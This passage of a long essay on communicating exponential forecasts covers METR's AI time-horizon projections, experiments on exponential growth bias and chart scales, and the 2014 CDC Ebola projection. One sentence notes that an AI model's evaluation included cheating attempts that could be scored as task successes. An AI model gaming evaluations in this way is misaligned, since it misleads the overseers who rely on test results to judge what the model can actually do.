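| Start at 24 hours | March 2027 | 78% | 85% |

Changing the starting value by a factor of two moves the median slightly more than these fairly large changes in the weights do. The lower starting value is also quite plausible, since it is close to the corrected horizon for Opus 4.6. The weight on a stall has the largest effect on the chance of reaching a one-month horizon by the end of 2028.

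The growth rate matters more for more distant targets. A factor of two in the starting value always adds or removes one doubling, but differences between growth rates add up over every doubling. The fastest and slowest components reach a working month about 450 days apart and a working year about 870 days apart.

METR estimated the doubling times of 89 and 131 days in January 2026, before its March correction lowered the recent horizons. The 12-hour starting value includes that correction. Lowering the most recent horizons by 20% would lengthen the 131-day doubling time to roughly 137 days and delay the June date by about three weeks, which is small compared with the differences in the table.

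### Checking the mixture against newer measurements

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The new suite reportedly includes much longer tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the result as a horizon of about one working week for systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are rounded and second-hand, but they allow a rough check.

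OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, 210 days after Opus 4.6. By then, the mixture's three growth rates would have raised the horizon from 12 hours to 62, 37 or 24 hours. Astra's horizon of a working week, or 40 hours, is closest to the middle value. If each measurement has a standard deviation of a factor of two, Bayes' rule changes the relative weights of the three growth rates from 29%, 41% and 29% to 29%, 44% and 28%, so seven months of progress hardly help to choose between them. The new figure is evidence against a stall that began in February, but not against one that begins next year.

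Restarting from 40 hours in September, with the same weights and allowance for error, brings the median forward from August to the end of June 2027. The chance of reaching a month by the end of 2027 rises from 66% to 73%. Because METR changed the tasks, some of the apparent progress since February may come from the new suite.

METR's investigation of Anthropic supports including a faster component. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate used a different capability index and included unreleased systems. If the 89-day doubling time had also halved, the time horizon would have passed 300 hours by September, far above the reported horizon of one week. The finding therefore justifies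 giving some weight to faster growth in future, but that growth has not yet appeared in the time horizons of public systems.

On the other side, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's trend implies. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the METR chart. These findings are a good reason to doubt that a working month on METR's tasks means a month of real research. They are weaker evidence about the date in the mixture, because that date concerns METR's own measure at 50% success. Newsroom America describes a related gap in METR's update, where systems asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

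A forecaster also has to set the rule for scoring task attempts in advance, because no choice of weights can make up for an unspecified rule. For example, if cheating attempts count as successes, METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol already put the time horizon past a working month.

### A model's output and its author's judgement

The 66% for the end of 2027 comes from a calculation. The forecaster's own estimate may be quite different, for instance because all three growth rates come from the same kind of test.

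A comparison by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute shows how large the difference can be. In 2022 the institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 89 experts predicted, among other things, how quickly spending on AI training and the efficiency of algorithms would grow. The following year, Epoch AI published a model that turns such inputs into a date for transformative AI. The tournament's follow-up survey defined transformative AI as AI that raises world output in one year to more than 15% above that of any earlier year.

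Epoch's model produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with the superforecasters' median inputs, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. With the experts' median inputs, the model produced 65%, while the experts gave 16% when asked directly.

Those direct answers imply little weight on the model, because the overall probability can't be lower than the model's output multiplied by the chance that the model is right. For the superforecasters, that chance could not exceed 3.75/53, or 7%. For the experts, the limit is 25%. These figures come from group medians, so they describe no single person's reasoning, and the participants had not seen the model when they made their forecasts. Some might have raised their estimates on learning what their inputs implied, while others might have rejected the model or revised the inputs. The comparison doesn't show who was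 right, but it does show that someone can agree with every input to a model and still almost entirely dismiss its result.

Epoch warned that the model's outputs were not its authors' overall views. Such a warning is more helpful when the authors also give their own estimate. An author whose mixture gives 66% but who believes 45% can publish both figures and explain the difference, so that readers can see whether the lower figure rests on evidence or on discomfort with the result.

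### Scenarios without probabilities

Some analysts prefer not to give a probability. They describe such problems as deeply uncertain, meaning that informed people can't agree on which model applies or how likely the outcomes are. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for rapid AI progress in the same way. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change that chance.

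The worked mixture gives this view some support. Its 66% depends on weights that nobody measured, and other defensible choices gave results from 51% to 78%, yet the figure looks like a measurement. Scenarios don't imply that precision. They also draw attention to the assumptions, so readers can discard a scenario once its assumptions fail.

Readers given scenarios without probabilities have to supply their own. The three scenarios for the 2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak ended at about 2,435, 3,508 and 10,839 cases. A health official who treats them as equally likely expects about 5,600 cases. One who gives the highest scenario a 10% chance and splits the rest evenly expects about 3,800. Both have to decide how many beds to prepare, and they have to guess whether the recent increase will last with less information than the modellers had.

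The defence analogy has the same difficulty. Planners can't prepare for everything, so Sarma and colleagues tell them to choose scenarios that are both plausible and consequential. Deciding that an attack on Taiwan is plausible enough to plan for, and that some other disaster isn't, already requires a rough judgement of probability.

A set of scenarios may not include what actually happens. In most rounds, the Scenario Modeling Hub created four scenarios by combining two values of one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two values of another. Howerton and colleagues could later check 19 of these factors, and for 14 of the factors the real value was mostly between the two assumed values. But in 7 of the 14 published rounds, a change in the dominant variant made the epidemic depart substantially from the scenarios' assumptions.

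Scenarios without probabilities work best when they differ in something the reader controls. A government deciding whether to vaccinate children needs to know what happens with and without vaccination, and the probability that it will choose vaccination is irrelevant. The case for adding probabilities is much stronger when the scenarios differ in something outside the reader's control, such as whether growth continues. The Hub's projections were a reasonable compromise, giving a 95% interval within each scenario but no probabilities for the scenarios.

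### Giving only bounds

Forecasters claim the least when they give only bounds. If the time horizon keeps growing from 12 hours at one of the three measured rates, it will reach a working month between January 2027 and April 2028. The later bound no longer holds if growth could stall, and the earlier one is less secure if growth could accelerate. Some firmer bounds come from outside the data. In an epidemic, for example, the number of people infected can't exceed the population.

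A forecaster can also give a range for a probability. A forecaster who considers every row of the sensitivity table defensible could put the chance of reaching a working month by the end of 2027 between about 50% and 80%. This avoids the false precision of 66% and stops readers from assuming 5% or 99%. The range isn't a confidence interval, because it covers only the assumptions the forecaster thought to vary. If a precaution is worth taking at 50%, the forecaster doesn't need to narrow the range, but if it is worth taking only above 70%, the range doesn't settle the decision and someone still has to choose the weights.

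## Choosing numbers, charts and words that readers understand

Most people underestimate how fast a compounding quantity grows, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. Readers can therefore badly misjudge a projection even when the forecaster has given an honest range. The size of the error depends partly on how the forecaster presents the growth, and experimenters have tested several ways of presenting it.

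### How people extend a growing series

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias in 1975, in *Misperception of exponential growth*. In one task, people saw an index of air pollution for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and guessed its value five years later. The numbers are the first five powers of e, rounded, so the same growth would take the index to e^10, or about 22,000. In tasks like this, two-thirds of the participants often gave answers less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

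Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, described such answers with a simple model. When a series multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it with a factor of

α·e^(βb),

where α is 1 or a little more and β is usually below 0.2. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, people extend the series at a fifth of its real growth rate, which would take the pollution index from 148 to only about 400. Showing them more points from the series did not improve their answers.

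In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people misjudged exponential series considerably less when the series shrank than when it grew. Even then, only about a quarter of the participants who saw numbers extended them correctly. A health agency could present a growing outbreak as a shrinking series by reporting that one person in 10,000 has the disease, then one in 5,000, then one in 2,500.

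People don't notice how far off they are, either. *Misperception of Exponential Growth: Are People Aware of Their Errors?* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer) reports an experiment with financial incentives in which participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy. A calculator can prevent arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't help someone who has misunderstood how the quantity grows.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) looked for the bias during a real epidemic. They ran three online studies in the second half of March 2020 with Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In the first study, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low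 for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did and gave higher figures for the early days.

### Whether correcting the bias changes support for precautions

In their second study, Lammers and colleagues gave a random half of the participants a three-sentence warning that US cases were doubling every three days and that people wrongly imagine steady growth. The warning brought their guesses closer to the real curve. Those participants also supported social distancing more than the others did (P = 0.019).

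In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. One group first wrote down estimates for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Its final estimates were 173% higher than those of the group that went straight to day 15, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024). Low P values like this one mean that chance alone would rarely produce such differences in support, but they don't measure how large the differences were.

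In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the third study in November 2020 with 124 political science students in Germany. The students learned that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, then estimated the total for 9 April without a calculator. A random half also received advice to double the number every three days, with space to write the intermediate results. Their average estimate was 142% higher than the other half's.

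The effect on the students' opinions was less clear. Approval of contact restrictions rose, with a P value of 0.037 or 0.013 depending on the statistical test, but approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks and part-time remote schooling did not rise significantly. With four measures tested separately, an explanation that had no effect on opinions would still have up to a 19% chance of producing at least one P value below 0.05. The sample was also too small to rule out modest effects on the other three measures.

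Jäckle and Ettensperger also reanalysed the original American data. They suspect that 10–15% of participants answered carelessly, because many gave implausibly high numbers even for the first step. Such random answers raise the average, which can make participants seem to understand exponential growth better than they do.

Another problem is that the researchers asked participants for a prediction but scored it against a projection of continued doubling. Five doublings from 50,000 make 1.6 million, but growth slowed, and the actual US total on 9 April was below 500,000. The researchers' scoring would treat a guess of 500,000 as badly biased, even though it was close to what happened. Expecting an epidemic to slow down is sensible, and some psychologists think this expectation explains part of the bias. It can't explain the bias in the first American study, though, because that study asked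 about days that had already passed.

Surveys have produced conflicting evidence on whether understanding exponential growth affects behaviour. *Understanding exponential growth amid pandemic*, which used data from Chile, China, Italy and the United States, found that people who understood exponential growth better were no more likely to practise social distancing. Worry was a much stronger predictor. According to MyJoyOnline's *the numerical error behind covid 19*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar found that people more prone to exponential growth bias complied less with advice such as wearing masks and washing hands. Neither result shows cause and effect, since people who worry about an epidemic may also learn more about it.

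Good evidence shows that a short explanation changes the numbers people give, but the evidence that it changes what they support or do is weak. A forecaster can still include intermediate steps with almost no extra effort, as Vallance did in his September 2020 briefing.

### Doubling times and time gained

The same growth can be described as 26% a day or as a doubling every three days, and the benefit of slowing it as cases avoided or time gained. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested all four combinations. They told 459 students at Swiss universities about an imaginary country with 974 cases, where hygiene and distancing would slow the spread. They presented the slowdown either as a drop in the daily growth rate from 26% to 9% or as an increase in the doubling time from 3 days to 8. Each student saw one version and estimated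 the benefit without a calculator.

| Growth given as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Students who underestimated the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate | Cases avoided in 30 days | 986,000 | 8,600 | 94% |
| Doubling time | Cases avoided in 30 days | 984,000 | 82,000 | 87% |
| Daily growth rate | Days gained before 1 million cases | 50 | 60 | 44% |
| Doubling time | Days gained before 1 million cases | 50 | 50 | 36% |

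Asking about time made by far the larger difference, probably because the calculation is so much easier. Going from 974 cases to a million takes about ten doublings. With the measures each doubling takes five days longer, so the country gains 10 × 5 = 50 days. In general,

time gained = log₂(threshold / present number) × (new doubling time − old doubling time).

Working out the cases avoided requires raising 2 to a power twice and subtracting.

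If people guess without bias, about half will guess too low, so the 44% and 36% for time show only that the students no longer leaned towards underestimating. Most of them still may not have known the answer.

Doubling times helped more clearly when the students estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days without any measures. The share who guessed too low fell from 90% with growth rates to 67% with doubling times, and the median answer rose from 15,000 to 256,000. The correct figure was about a million. The later article *Intuition and exponential growth* gives the same medians and percentages for the slower growth rate, so it appears to use the same data and shouldn't count as a replication.

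Schonger and Sele also asked students to estimate the number of cases with and without the measures. Among students who had estimated the benefit first, 66% of those given growth rates and 76% of those given doubling times estimated a benefit smaller than the difference between their own two case numbers. A forecaster who wants readers to know what a precaution achieves should therefore print the difference between the two curves instead of leaving readers to work it out. Warning readers about the bias is no substitute, because more than 80% of the students asked about cases believed that other people would guess too low, and most still guessed too low themselves.

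These results come from one online experiment with students who were not studying science or engineering and were paid the same whether or not they answered correctly. It measured their answers about an imaginary country, not whether they would stay at home. Presenting time rather than cases had such a large advantage that it probably helps other readers too, but the percentages may well differ.

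A reproduction number has a worse defect than a growth rate, because it contains no information about time. Pellis and colleagues point out that a basic reproduction number of 2.2 is compatible with a doubling time of either 7.4 or about 3.5 days, depending on how soon infected people pass on the disease. After 30 days, the faster epidemic would be more than 20 times as large as the slower one. Reproduction numbers are useful for estimating how much transmission has to fall, but anyone deciding how soon to act also needs the doubling time.

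The formula for time gained also works for AI time horizons. If the doubling time rose from 131 to 262 days, a horizon starting at 12 hours would reach a working month about 500 days later than it otherwise would. The experiments suggest that readers will find this delay easier to judge than a comparison of horizons on a fixed date, although all the experiments were about disease.

### Linear and logarithmic charts

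The straight lines on logarithmic charts should be easy for readers to extend. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extrapolate trends in scatterplots and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. But after extending the line on a logarithmic chart, readers must also convert its height into a number.

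Many readers misread logarithmic charts. In an online experiment, Romano, Sotis and colleagues, in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), showed Americans the same death counts on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Asked which of two weeks had more deaths, about 84% answered correctly with the linear chart and 41% with the logarithmic one. The mistake is easy to make because, on a logarithmic chart, a rise from 100 deaths to 1,000 is more than five times as tall as a rise from 10,000 to 15,000, although the first adds only 900 deaths and the second adds 5,000.

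Romano and colleagues also found that the scale changed people's policy preferences, and recommended linear charts as the default for the public. A Canadian experiment by Sevi and colleagues, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* (2020), found no such effect on support for lockdowns. The experiments differed in country and exact questions, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Together they give forecasters good reason to worry about comprehension, but much less reason to expect a linear chart to win support for a policy.

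According to Iowa State University's *BBC discusses Bhattacharya paper*, Bhattacharya and his co-authors speculated that logarithmic charts in the news were counter-productive because they made exponential growth look linear. That is plausible, but they hadn't tested it. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski argues for logarithmic scales because they let readers see the growth rate as a slope. He thinks they work particularly well alongside doublings and the paths of places where the epidemic is further advanced.

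*The exponential growth bias in graphs* compared humanities students with students of formal sciences before and after a short lesson. Both groups did equally well before the lesson, but the students with more mathematical training learned more from it. A technical audience may therefore need the same explanation as everyone else, though it is more likely to benefit. A scale that didn't suit the context also strongly affected how people interpreted the charts.

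The choice of axis should depend on the reader's question. Someone who wants to know how many hospital beds will be full needs a linear axis, while someone checking whether growth has slowed needs a logarithmic one with guide lines for a few doubling times. If there is room, a forecaster can print both charts, with a sentence below each explaining what to look for.

The scale also changes how large the uncertainty looks, which matters especially for early projections. The random-walk projection for 26 February 2020 was 1.5 billion cases, uncertain by a factor of 35 either way. On a logarithmic axis from 1 case to 10 billion, the band around it takes up less than a third of the chart's height. On a linear axis, the band would visibly extend to 52 billion, more than six times the world's population, and readers could easily see that the projection had failed. A logarithmic chart of such a projection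 should label the band's upper and lower values. The same precaution makes sense for charts of AI time horizons, although these experiments used epidemics and abstract trends.

### Ranges, hedges and trust

Forecasters sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments, 5,780 people in total saw figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, while numerical ranges had little effect on trust.

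One of the experiments took place on the BBC News website, so this result doesn't depend entirely on people answering survey questions. But the figures described the present or the past, and their ranges were fairly narrow. A projection that runs from thousands of cases to millions might reduce trust in the forecaster more, and arguably should. The experiments do support replacing "roughly" or "there is some uncertainty" with a numerical range. Deriving that range is a separate task, and a badly derived one will look just as trustworthy to readers.

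Words for probability are even less reliable than vague hedges about quantities. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 people what probabilities such terms conveyed in sentences from IPCC reports. The answers differed considerably from the IPCC's definitions, even when participants could look up the definitions, and varied with participants' views on climate change.

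Budescu and colleagues found the same problem in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), a survey covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word, as in "likely (66–100%)", brought their interpretations closer to the definitions. The number of countries and languages makes the evidence for this format unusually broad, but the survey tested isolated sentences, and people may read a whole report differently.

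Verbal labels lose information near their boundaries, even when readers understand them perfectly. In the AI mixture, the chance of reaching a working month by the end of 2027 was 66% with the original weights and 54% with a higher chance of a stall. The IPCC's terms would describe this as a change from "likely" to "about as likely as not", which sounds like a change of mind. Forecasters who have a percentage should therefore report it.

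"Exponential" is another word to explain or replace. Many people use it to mean "very fast", and Jäckle and Ettensperger note that German politicians often used it without explanation. *Microbial Primer* stresses that exponential growth can be slow at first. Its example is an Olympic swimming pool that starts with one drop of water, and the amount doubles every ten seconds. After five minutes the pool is about 1.5% full, and one minute later it overflows. A phrase such as "doubling every ten seconds" is more informative than "exponential" and about as short.

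Projections of AI progress also need a unit that readers can picture. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends METR's trend to project AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". The trend tracks the length of tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time, and there is no agreed sense in which completing tasks 5,000 times longer makes a system 5,000 times more capable. GPT-4 completes tasks of 3.5 minutes about 50% of the time, and multiplying that length by 5,000 gives about 290 hours, or less than two months of human work. This is still a striking claim, but readers can picture it and later check it. O'Neill and colleagues also caution that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks, and that caveat belongs in the same sentence as the number.

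### Rewriting a bad sentence

The five case counts from January 2020 could have led someone to write:

> Cases will reach 1 billion by late February.

The arithmetic is right, but the sentence presents a projection as a prediction. The first correction is to add the assumption:

> If confirmed cases keep growing as fast as they did from 23 to 27 January, they will reach 1 billion by late February.

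This version is defensible, but it still relies on a single fitted doubling time of 1.7 days. Suppose the writer allows for better detection of cases and judges that the true doubling time could be as long as a week:

> If confirmed cases keep doubling every 1.7 to 7 days, there will be between 90,000 and 1 billion by 26 February.

The range is honest but nearly useless, because its top is more than 10,000 times its bottom. Asking when cases will pass a threshold makes it manageable. Going from 4,515 cases to 100,000 takes about four and a half doublings:

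> If confirmed cases keep doubling every 1.7 to 7 days, they will pass 100,000 between 4 and 28 February.

Ideally the threshold is one at which readers would do something differently, such as the number of patients that local hospitals can treat. The final version adds the reasons the projection could fail and the date of the next check:

> Confirmed cases rose from 830 on 23 January to 4,515 on 27 January. If they keep doubling every 1.7 to 7 days, they will pass 100,000 between 4 and 28 February. The range is wide because some of the recent rise may be older cases that doctors are only now finding. The confirmed count could reach 100,000 later, or never, if restrictions and caution slow the spread or if laboratories can't test enough people. We will update this estimate on 3 February.

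The assumption and the range are in the same sentence as the number because journalists may quote only that sentence. The range reflects the writer's judgement about the growth rate and isn't a 95% interval. A writer who has estimated the probability that the outcome will fall within the range should add it as a percentage.

A projection without the billion can still warn the public, even if it makes the danger look smaller. At the fast end of the range, cases still rise more than twentyfold in eight days, which is alarming enough to justify attention. This projection is also much easier to check. By 3 February, the total would be about 9,000 if cases doubled every week and about 80,000 if they doubled every 1.7 days, so one week of new data would greatly narrow the range.

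## Publishing a projection one is not confident in

A forecaster with a carefully worded projection still has to decide whether to publish it now or wait for better data. Waiting can help a lot when growth is fast. In the example from January 2020, one more week of data would have shown whether confirmed cases were heading for 9,000 or 80,000. But people who must decide what to do meanwhile will rely on whatever they have already heard.

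On 4 February 2020, a friend asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson what precautions to take against the coronavirus. He replied that he thought the ordinary flu was a much greater risk, though the new virus was worth watching. By the end of March, both of her parents had COVID-19. Aaronson apologised to her in *On “armchair epidemiology”*, noting that his reply had been technically correct. But she had asked what to do, and his answer implied that she needn't do anything, so it served as a forecast even though he hadn't intended one.

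Aaronson blamed his emotions more than a lack of information. By late February he accepted that millions might die, but he took several more weeks to act as if he believed it. Some of his readers had similar stories. One had supported cancelling a physics conference in mid-February, and the head of department accused them, in front of colleagues, of fear-mongering. Another had worked out that 3 million Americans might die, thought this sounded crazy, and told friends 30,000 instead, while admitting to them that this was chickening out.

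The philosopher Toby Ord, discussing AI, makes a more general argument for speaking early. Scientists usually stay silent until their evidence meets a conventional standard, such as a P value below 0.05. Ord thinks this is the wrong norm when the stakes are very high, because policymakers need the partial evidence that already exists. The norm keeps false claims out of the scientific literature, where a year's delay often does little harm, but a government may have to act sooner than that. Ord also thinks many audiences appreciate it when experts admit uncertainty, though he says he doesn't know the best way to communicate it.

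Aaronson's experience is weaker evidence for a general policy. He recommended listening to the outsiders who had raised the alarm early, and a commenter asked how many other outsiders had been wrong. Aaronson answered that people should trust the ones who had been wrong less. That is sensible, but applying it requires a record of all the warnings, including forgotten ones.

### The Ebola projection of September 2014

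In the summer of 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had to make this choice about Ebola. The World Health Organization (WHO) had reported 3,685 cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone by 31 August. Senior CDC officials asked Martin Meltzer, the agency's best-known disease modeller, how bad the epidemic could get without more help and how much aid could achieve. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) published their answer on 23 September in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*.

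Their model, EbolaResponse, was an Excel spreadsheet. People started out susceptible, incubated the virus for about six days after infection, and were then infectious for six more. A patient in hospital infected 0.02 people per day on average, a patient isolated at home or in the community infected 0.03, and a patient without effective isolation infected 0.3. Over six days, these rates come to 0.12, 0.18 and 1.8 people. For late August, the modellers assumed that 10% of Liberia's patients were in hospital and 8% were isolated elsewhere. The average patient therefore infected

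0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5 people,

so the epidemic grew. With 25% in hospital and 45% isolated elsewhere, the average falls to

0.25 × 0.12 + 0.45 × 0.18 + 0.30 × 1.8 ≈ 0.65 people,

and the epidemic shrinks about as fast as it had grown. The paper included a scenario like this, in which 70% of patients are isolated by late December and the epidemic is almost over by 20 January 2015.

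The other main scenario assumed no additional aid and no change in people's behaviour. Reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone were doubling about every 20 days. If that trend continued, there would be about 8,000 reported cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January. To allow for unreported cases, the modellers compared the number of hospital beds their model predicted would be in use on 28 August with experts' estimates of the actual number. This gave a correction factor of 2.5, which raised the January figure to 1.4 million.

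The modellers adjusted their inputs until the curve matched the reported cases, and they judged the match by eye. The model's totals for 9 September in Liberia and 13 September in Sierra Leone were within 9% of the reported totals. But a test two weeks ahead is little evidence that the projection for January, almost five months after the last data, was accurate. Meltzer and colleagues themselves warned that it might be better to limit projections to about three months.

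The CDC modelers gave no interval for the growth rate in their Ebola projection. They described the gap between the corrected and uncorrected totals as the potential range of uncertainty in case numbers, and a CDC fact sheet, reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *CDC Statements On MMWR Ebola Estimates* (2014), called 550,000 to 1.4 million "a range". That range reflected only uncertainty about undercounting. The projection implies a doubling time of about 18 days between 30 September and 20 January. A doubling time of 25 days would have given about 180,000 reported cases, far below the range's lower end.

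WHO published a much lower figure on the same day. Its team estimated that the three countries would have more than 20,000 cases by early November if control measures didn't change, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *Ebola cases to explode without drastic action* (Larson and Dosso, 2014) reports that Christopher Dye, a co-author of the WHO study, said the team had "rather modestly" stopped at 2 November and that continuing to 2 January would give hundreds of thousands of cases. If CDC's 8,000 cases at the end of September kept doubling every 20 days, they would reach about 25,000 by 2 November, so the two agencies mainly disagreed about how far ahead to extend the curve.

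### How the caveats got lost

The figure of 1.4 million appears in the results section of the CDC paper, in a sentence that also states its conditions, but not in the abstract. The abstract gives totals for 30 September and ends by calling the higher projections "very unlikely" once the promised aid is in place. By the end of the day, the 1.4 million figure was in headlines in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, according to CJR's *Don't treat worst-case scenarios as facts* (2014). CDC had encouraged this by repeating the figure in its fact sheet and in its *Questions and Answers* (2014), which called the estimates "a warning and a call to action".

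CDC director Tom Frieden tried to put the number in context at a press briefing (CDC, 2014). He said he was confident that the most dire projections would not come true, given the response already under way. When a reporter later asked about "the projections", Frieden objected that "These are not projections" but outlines of what might happen in different scenarios. They were projections by the IPCC's definition, and Frieden had used the word himself a few minutes earlier.

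Another reporter asked whether CDC would produce a number that took the relief effort into account. Frieden didn't give one, and said coverage would unavoidably focus on the big figure. But CDC had made this more likely by publishing only the projection, and not Frieden's confident forecast that the actual number would be lower. The scenario with 70% isolation didn't give reporters an alternative figure either, because the paper described its result as an epidemic that had almost ended and gave no total to compare with 1.4 million.

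Some news reports kept the context. Kane's PBS NewsHour article (2014) put 1.4 million in the headline but followed it with "How likely is that?" and covered the age of the data, Frieden's expectation and the 70% scenario. UN News' *As global response lags, UN warns 20,000 may be infected by November* (2014) put the condition before the number by beginning its first sentence with "Unless". Avian Flu Diary found that the caveats were generally much further down the page in other reports. In *Dire Predictions On Ebola's Spread From Top Health Organizations*, NPR's Doucleff (2014) asked of the agency, "Are they trying to scare us?"

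Even careful readers could lose track of what the numbers counted. The *Columbia Journalism Review* criticised journalists for treating an unlikely scenario as fact, but it described CDC's figures of 8,000 and 21,000 for 30 September as best-case and worst-case scenarios, and noted that the actual count, 7,178, was far below 21,000. The 21,000 included unreported cases, so the count of reported cases should have been compared with the 8,000 instead. That projection was about 11% too high, or more if the 7,178 included cases in Guinea, which the projection didn't cover.

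### What aid achieved and what the model missed

About 21,000 cases had occurred by mid-January, and AP's *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy* described the projection as 65 times too high. That comparison is between an estimate that included unreported cases and a count of reported ones, and the count probably includes Guinea, which the projection left out. The projected 550,000 was about 30 times the number of reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone alone.

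CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) gives separate figures for the two countries on 27 December.

| Country | Cases projected | Cases reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The projection was too low for Sierra Leone, so the entire overshoot came from Liberia, which accounted for 97% of the projected total. When cases double at different speeds in two countries, the faster one soon makes up almost all of the total.

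Some evidence suggests that aid made a large difference. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues) cites an estimate that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* (Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues, 2015) reports that incidence fell in many areas in December as new beds became available. The timing doesn't prove that the beds caused the fall. Any estimate of prevented cases also relies on an assumption about how many there would have been otherwise, so it can't confirm that the original projection was sound.

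The later surge of aid also can't fully explain why growth stopped in Liberia. Weekly cases there peaked at about 600 in mid-September, before CDC published its paper. On the day of publication, the American military command had been in the country for only about a week, and officials acknowledged that the 1,700 treatment beds the United States had promised would take time. Most of that aid could not have had an effect before growth stopped, although earlier work by Liberians and aid organisations may have contributed.

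Bryan Lewis, a modeller at Virginia Tech, originally estimated that several hundred thousand Liberians could become infected. He later told Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models* that people's behaviour was also changing and he thought this was why things were improving. In Lofa County, once the centre of the Liberian outbreak, cases fell from hundreds per week in August to four in the first week of November. CDC credits both treatment beds and work with local communities. Because these efforts overlapped, case counts alone can't show how much each contributed.

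Meltzer told Scientific American that his forecasts assumed "nothing will change", and that he had left out the interventions because their effect was hard to predict. The paper listed spontaneous changes in behaviour as its first limitation. So the outcome doesn't refute the conditional claim, just as the lower case counts in October 2020 didn't refute Vallance's. But people who see their neighbours dying of a disease usually become more careful, so five months without any change was very unlikely. Modellers could have allowed for this, and at least one model of the Liberian outbreak did let the rates of hospitalisation and safe burial vary over time.

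Leaving out behaviour also gave donors the wrong comparison. To judge what aid would achieve, they needed a projection of the epidemic without aid in which people still reacted to the danger. Assuming that people wouldn't react makes aid look more effective than it is.

Like CDC, *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola* forecast continued growth, with an increasingly severe epidemic and no sign of a peak by the end of 2014. *Spatiotemporal Evolution of Ebola Virus Disease at Sub-National Level* notes that most early models used cumulative national data, a practice that produced misleadingly narrow intervals in simulations by King and colleagues.

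AP presented the article by King and colleagues as a criticism of Meltzer and others. The article doesn't cite the CDC paper, but much of its advice still applies. King and colleagues advise against forecasting with deterministic models, which always produce the same curve from the same inputs. These models leave out chance events in the epidemic, so the uncertainty in their forecasts grows too slowly as they project further ahead.

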